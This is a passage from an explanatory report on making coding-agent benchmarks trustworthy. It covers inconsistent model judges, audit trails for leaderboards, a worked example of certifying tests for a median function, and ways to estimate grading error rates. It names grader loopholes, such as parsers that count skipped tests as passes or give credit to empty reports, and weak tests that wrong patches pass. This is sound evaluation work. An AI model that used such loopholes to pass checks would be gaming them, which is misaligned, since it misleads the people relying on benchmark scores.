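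A model judge with a rubric, a list of points to check, is cheaper but can be inconsistent. The benchmark MCP-Atlas uses one to score written answers on 500 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge identical input twice, with randomness set to its minimum, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by 5%, but on 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were 4% off, and on 40 it accepted numbers that were 6% off. A test can apply the 5% limit exactly. Judges are more useful for qualities that can't be written as tests, and for finding patches where a person should check the test's verdict.

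### Audit trails

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score should come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how the designers limited leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should show a second score for them. Ganhotra wants the same audit trail for companies' internal benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE, whose composition outsiders can't examine.

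Publishing audit details has already helped other researchers, though nobody has measured whether audit trails make scores more accurate. OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings for SWE-bench, and two teams, Aggarwal and Hu and the ExLabel group, used them to test their auditors. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the overall result of its SWE-Bench Pro audit without its verdict on each task. Other teams therefore can't check those verdicts or remove the same tasks.

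### From specification to release: a worked example

Zhang and colleagues certify a task by checking that its tests accept the reference solution, reject some wrong attempts, and give the same verdicts on three runs. They also delete individual checks to see whether any wrong attempt then passes. A stricter version might work as follows for the median function.

The designer **writes a specification** stating that `median(xs)` returns the median of a list of numbers, raises a `ValueError` if the list is empty, and leaves the list unchanged. The designer also notes what the specification leaves open, such as the wording of the error and whether the answer is 2 or 2.0. Someone who hasn't seen the tests or the reference solution then reads it and lists any questions.

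Each assertion in the tests should correspond to a sentence in the specification. The tests call the function on [3, 1, 2], [4, 1, 3, 2] and an empty list, compare answers as numbers instead of text, and check that the original list hasn't changed.

**Run known solutions.** The designer fixes the environment and grades several programs whose correct verdict is already known:

| Submission | Required verdict | What it checks |
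|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, repeatedly | Pass | The tests aren't flaky |
| Empty patch | Fail | The tests require some work |
| Function that returns nothing | Fail | The tests check the answer |
| Version that always averages two central values | Pass | 2.0 counts as 2 |
| Python's own `statistics.median` | Pass | A more specific kind of `ValueError` counts |
| Version that returns the upper middle value | Fail | Lists of even length |
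| Version that sorts the original list | Fail | The list must stay unchanged |
| NumPy's `median` | Fail | It returns NaN for an empty list instead of raising an error |

Twenty passes in a row by the reference solution rule out a failure rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, and 300 rule out a rate above 1%.

The designer should also confirm that the harness reads the results correctly. *VerifierBench* (2026) excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the parser counted skipped tests as passes, and found that a SWE-bench grader gave full credit when a report contained no tests. Testing the harness on a log with one skipped test and on an empty log would expose both faults.

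The programs used to check a task's tests should include less obvious variants, and the wrong ones need to be plausible. Zhang and colleagues used only an empty patch and a reference solution with one line missing as wrong programs, so their checks passed 138 of 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which other researchers found many weak tests. Pilot runs by several agents provide more realistic mistakes. People who have read only the specification are the best source of correct programs. If a wrong program passes, the designer adds a test and then reruns all the correct programs, since the new test might reject them.

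**Measure the error rates.** One task is too few for this, so the designer combines many. Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches, of which 600 pass. Experts read a random 100 of the passing patches and find 6 wrong, then read 100 of the failing ones and find 10 correct. For all 1,000 patches, this implies about 36 wrong passes and 40 correct failures:

- The true success rate is (564 + 40) / 1,000, or 60.4%.
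- The false-positive rate is 36 of the 396 wrong patches, or 9.1%.
- The false-negative rate is 40 of the 604 correct patches, or 6.6%.

The report should say what each percentage is a share of, since the same mistakes make up 6% of passes and 9.1% of wrong patches. It should also give the uncertainty. If 6 of 100 patches are found to be wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%, and the range is wider if many of the patches come from the same few tasks.

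When releasing the benchmark, the designer publishes the specification, a version number, the exact environment, the error rates and the score of an agent that does nothing. Publishing every test and variant would make the benchmark easier to check but would also give future models the answers, so the designer should keep some tasks private but let outside reviewers inspect them. The designer also stores every graded patch, so that maintainers who repair a faulty test can rerun the known solutions and regrade the old patches.
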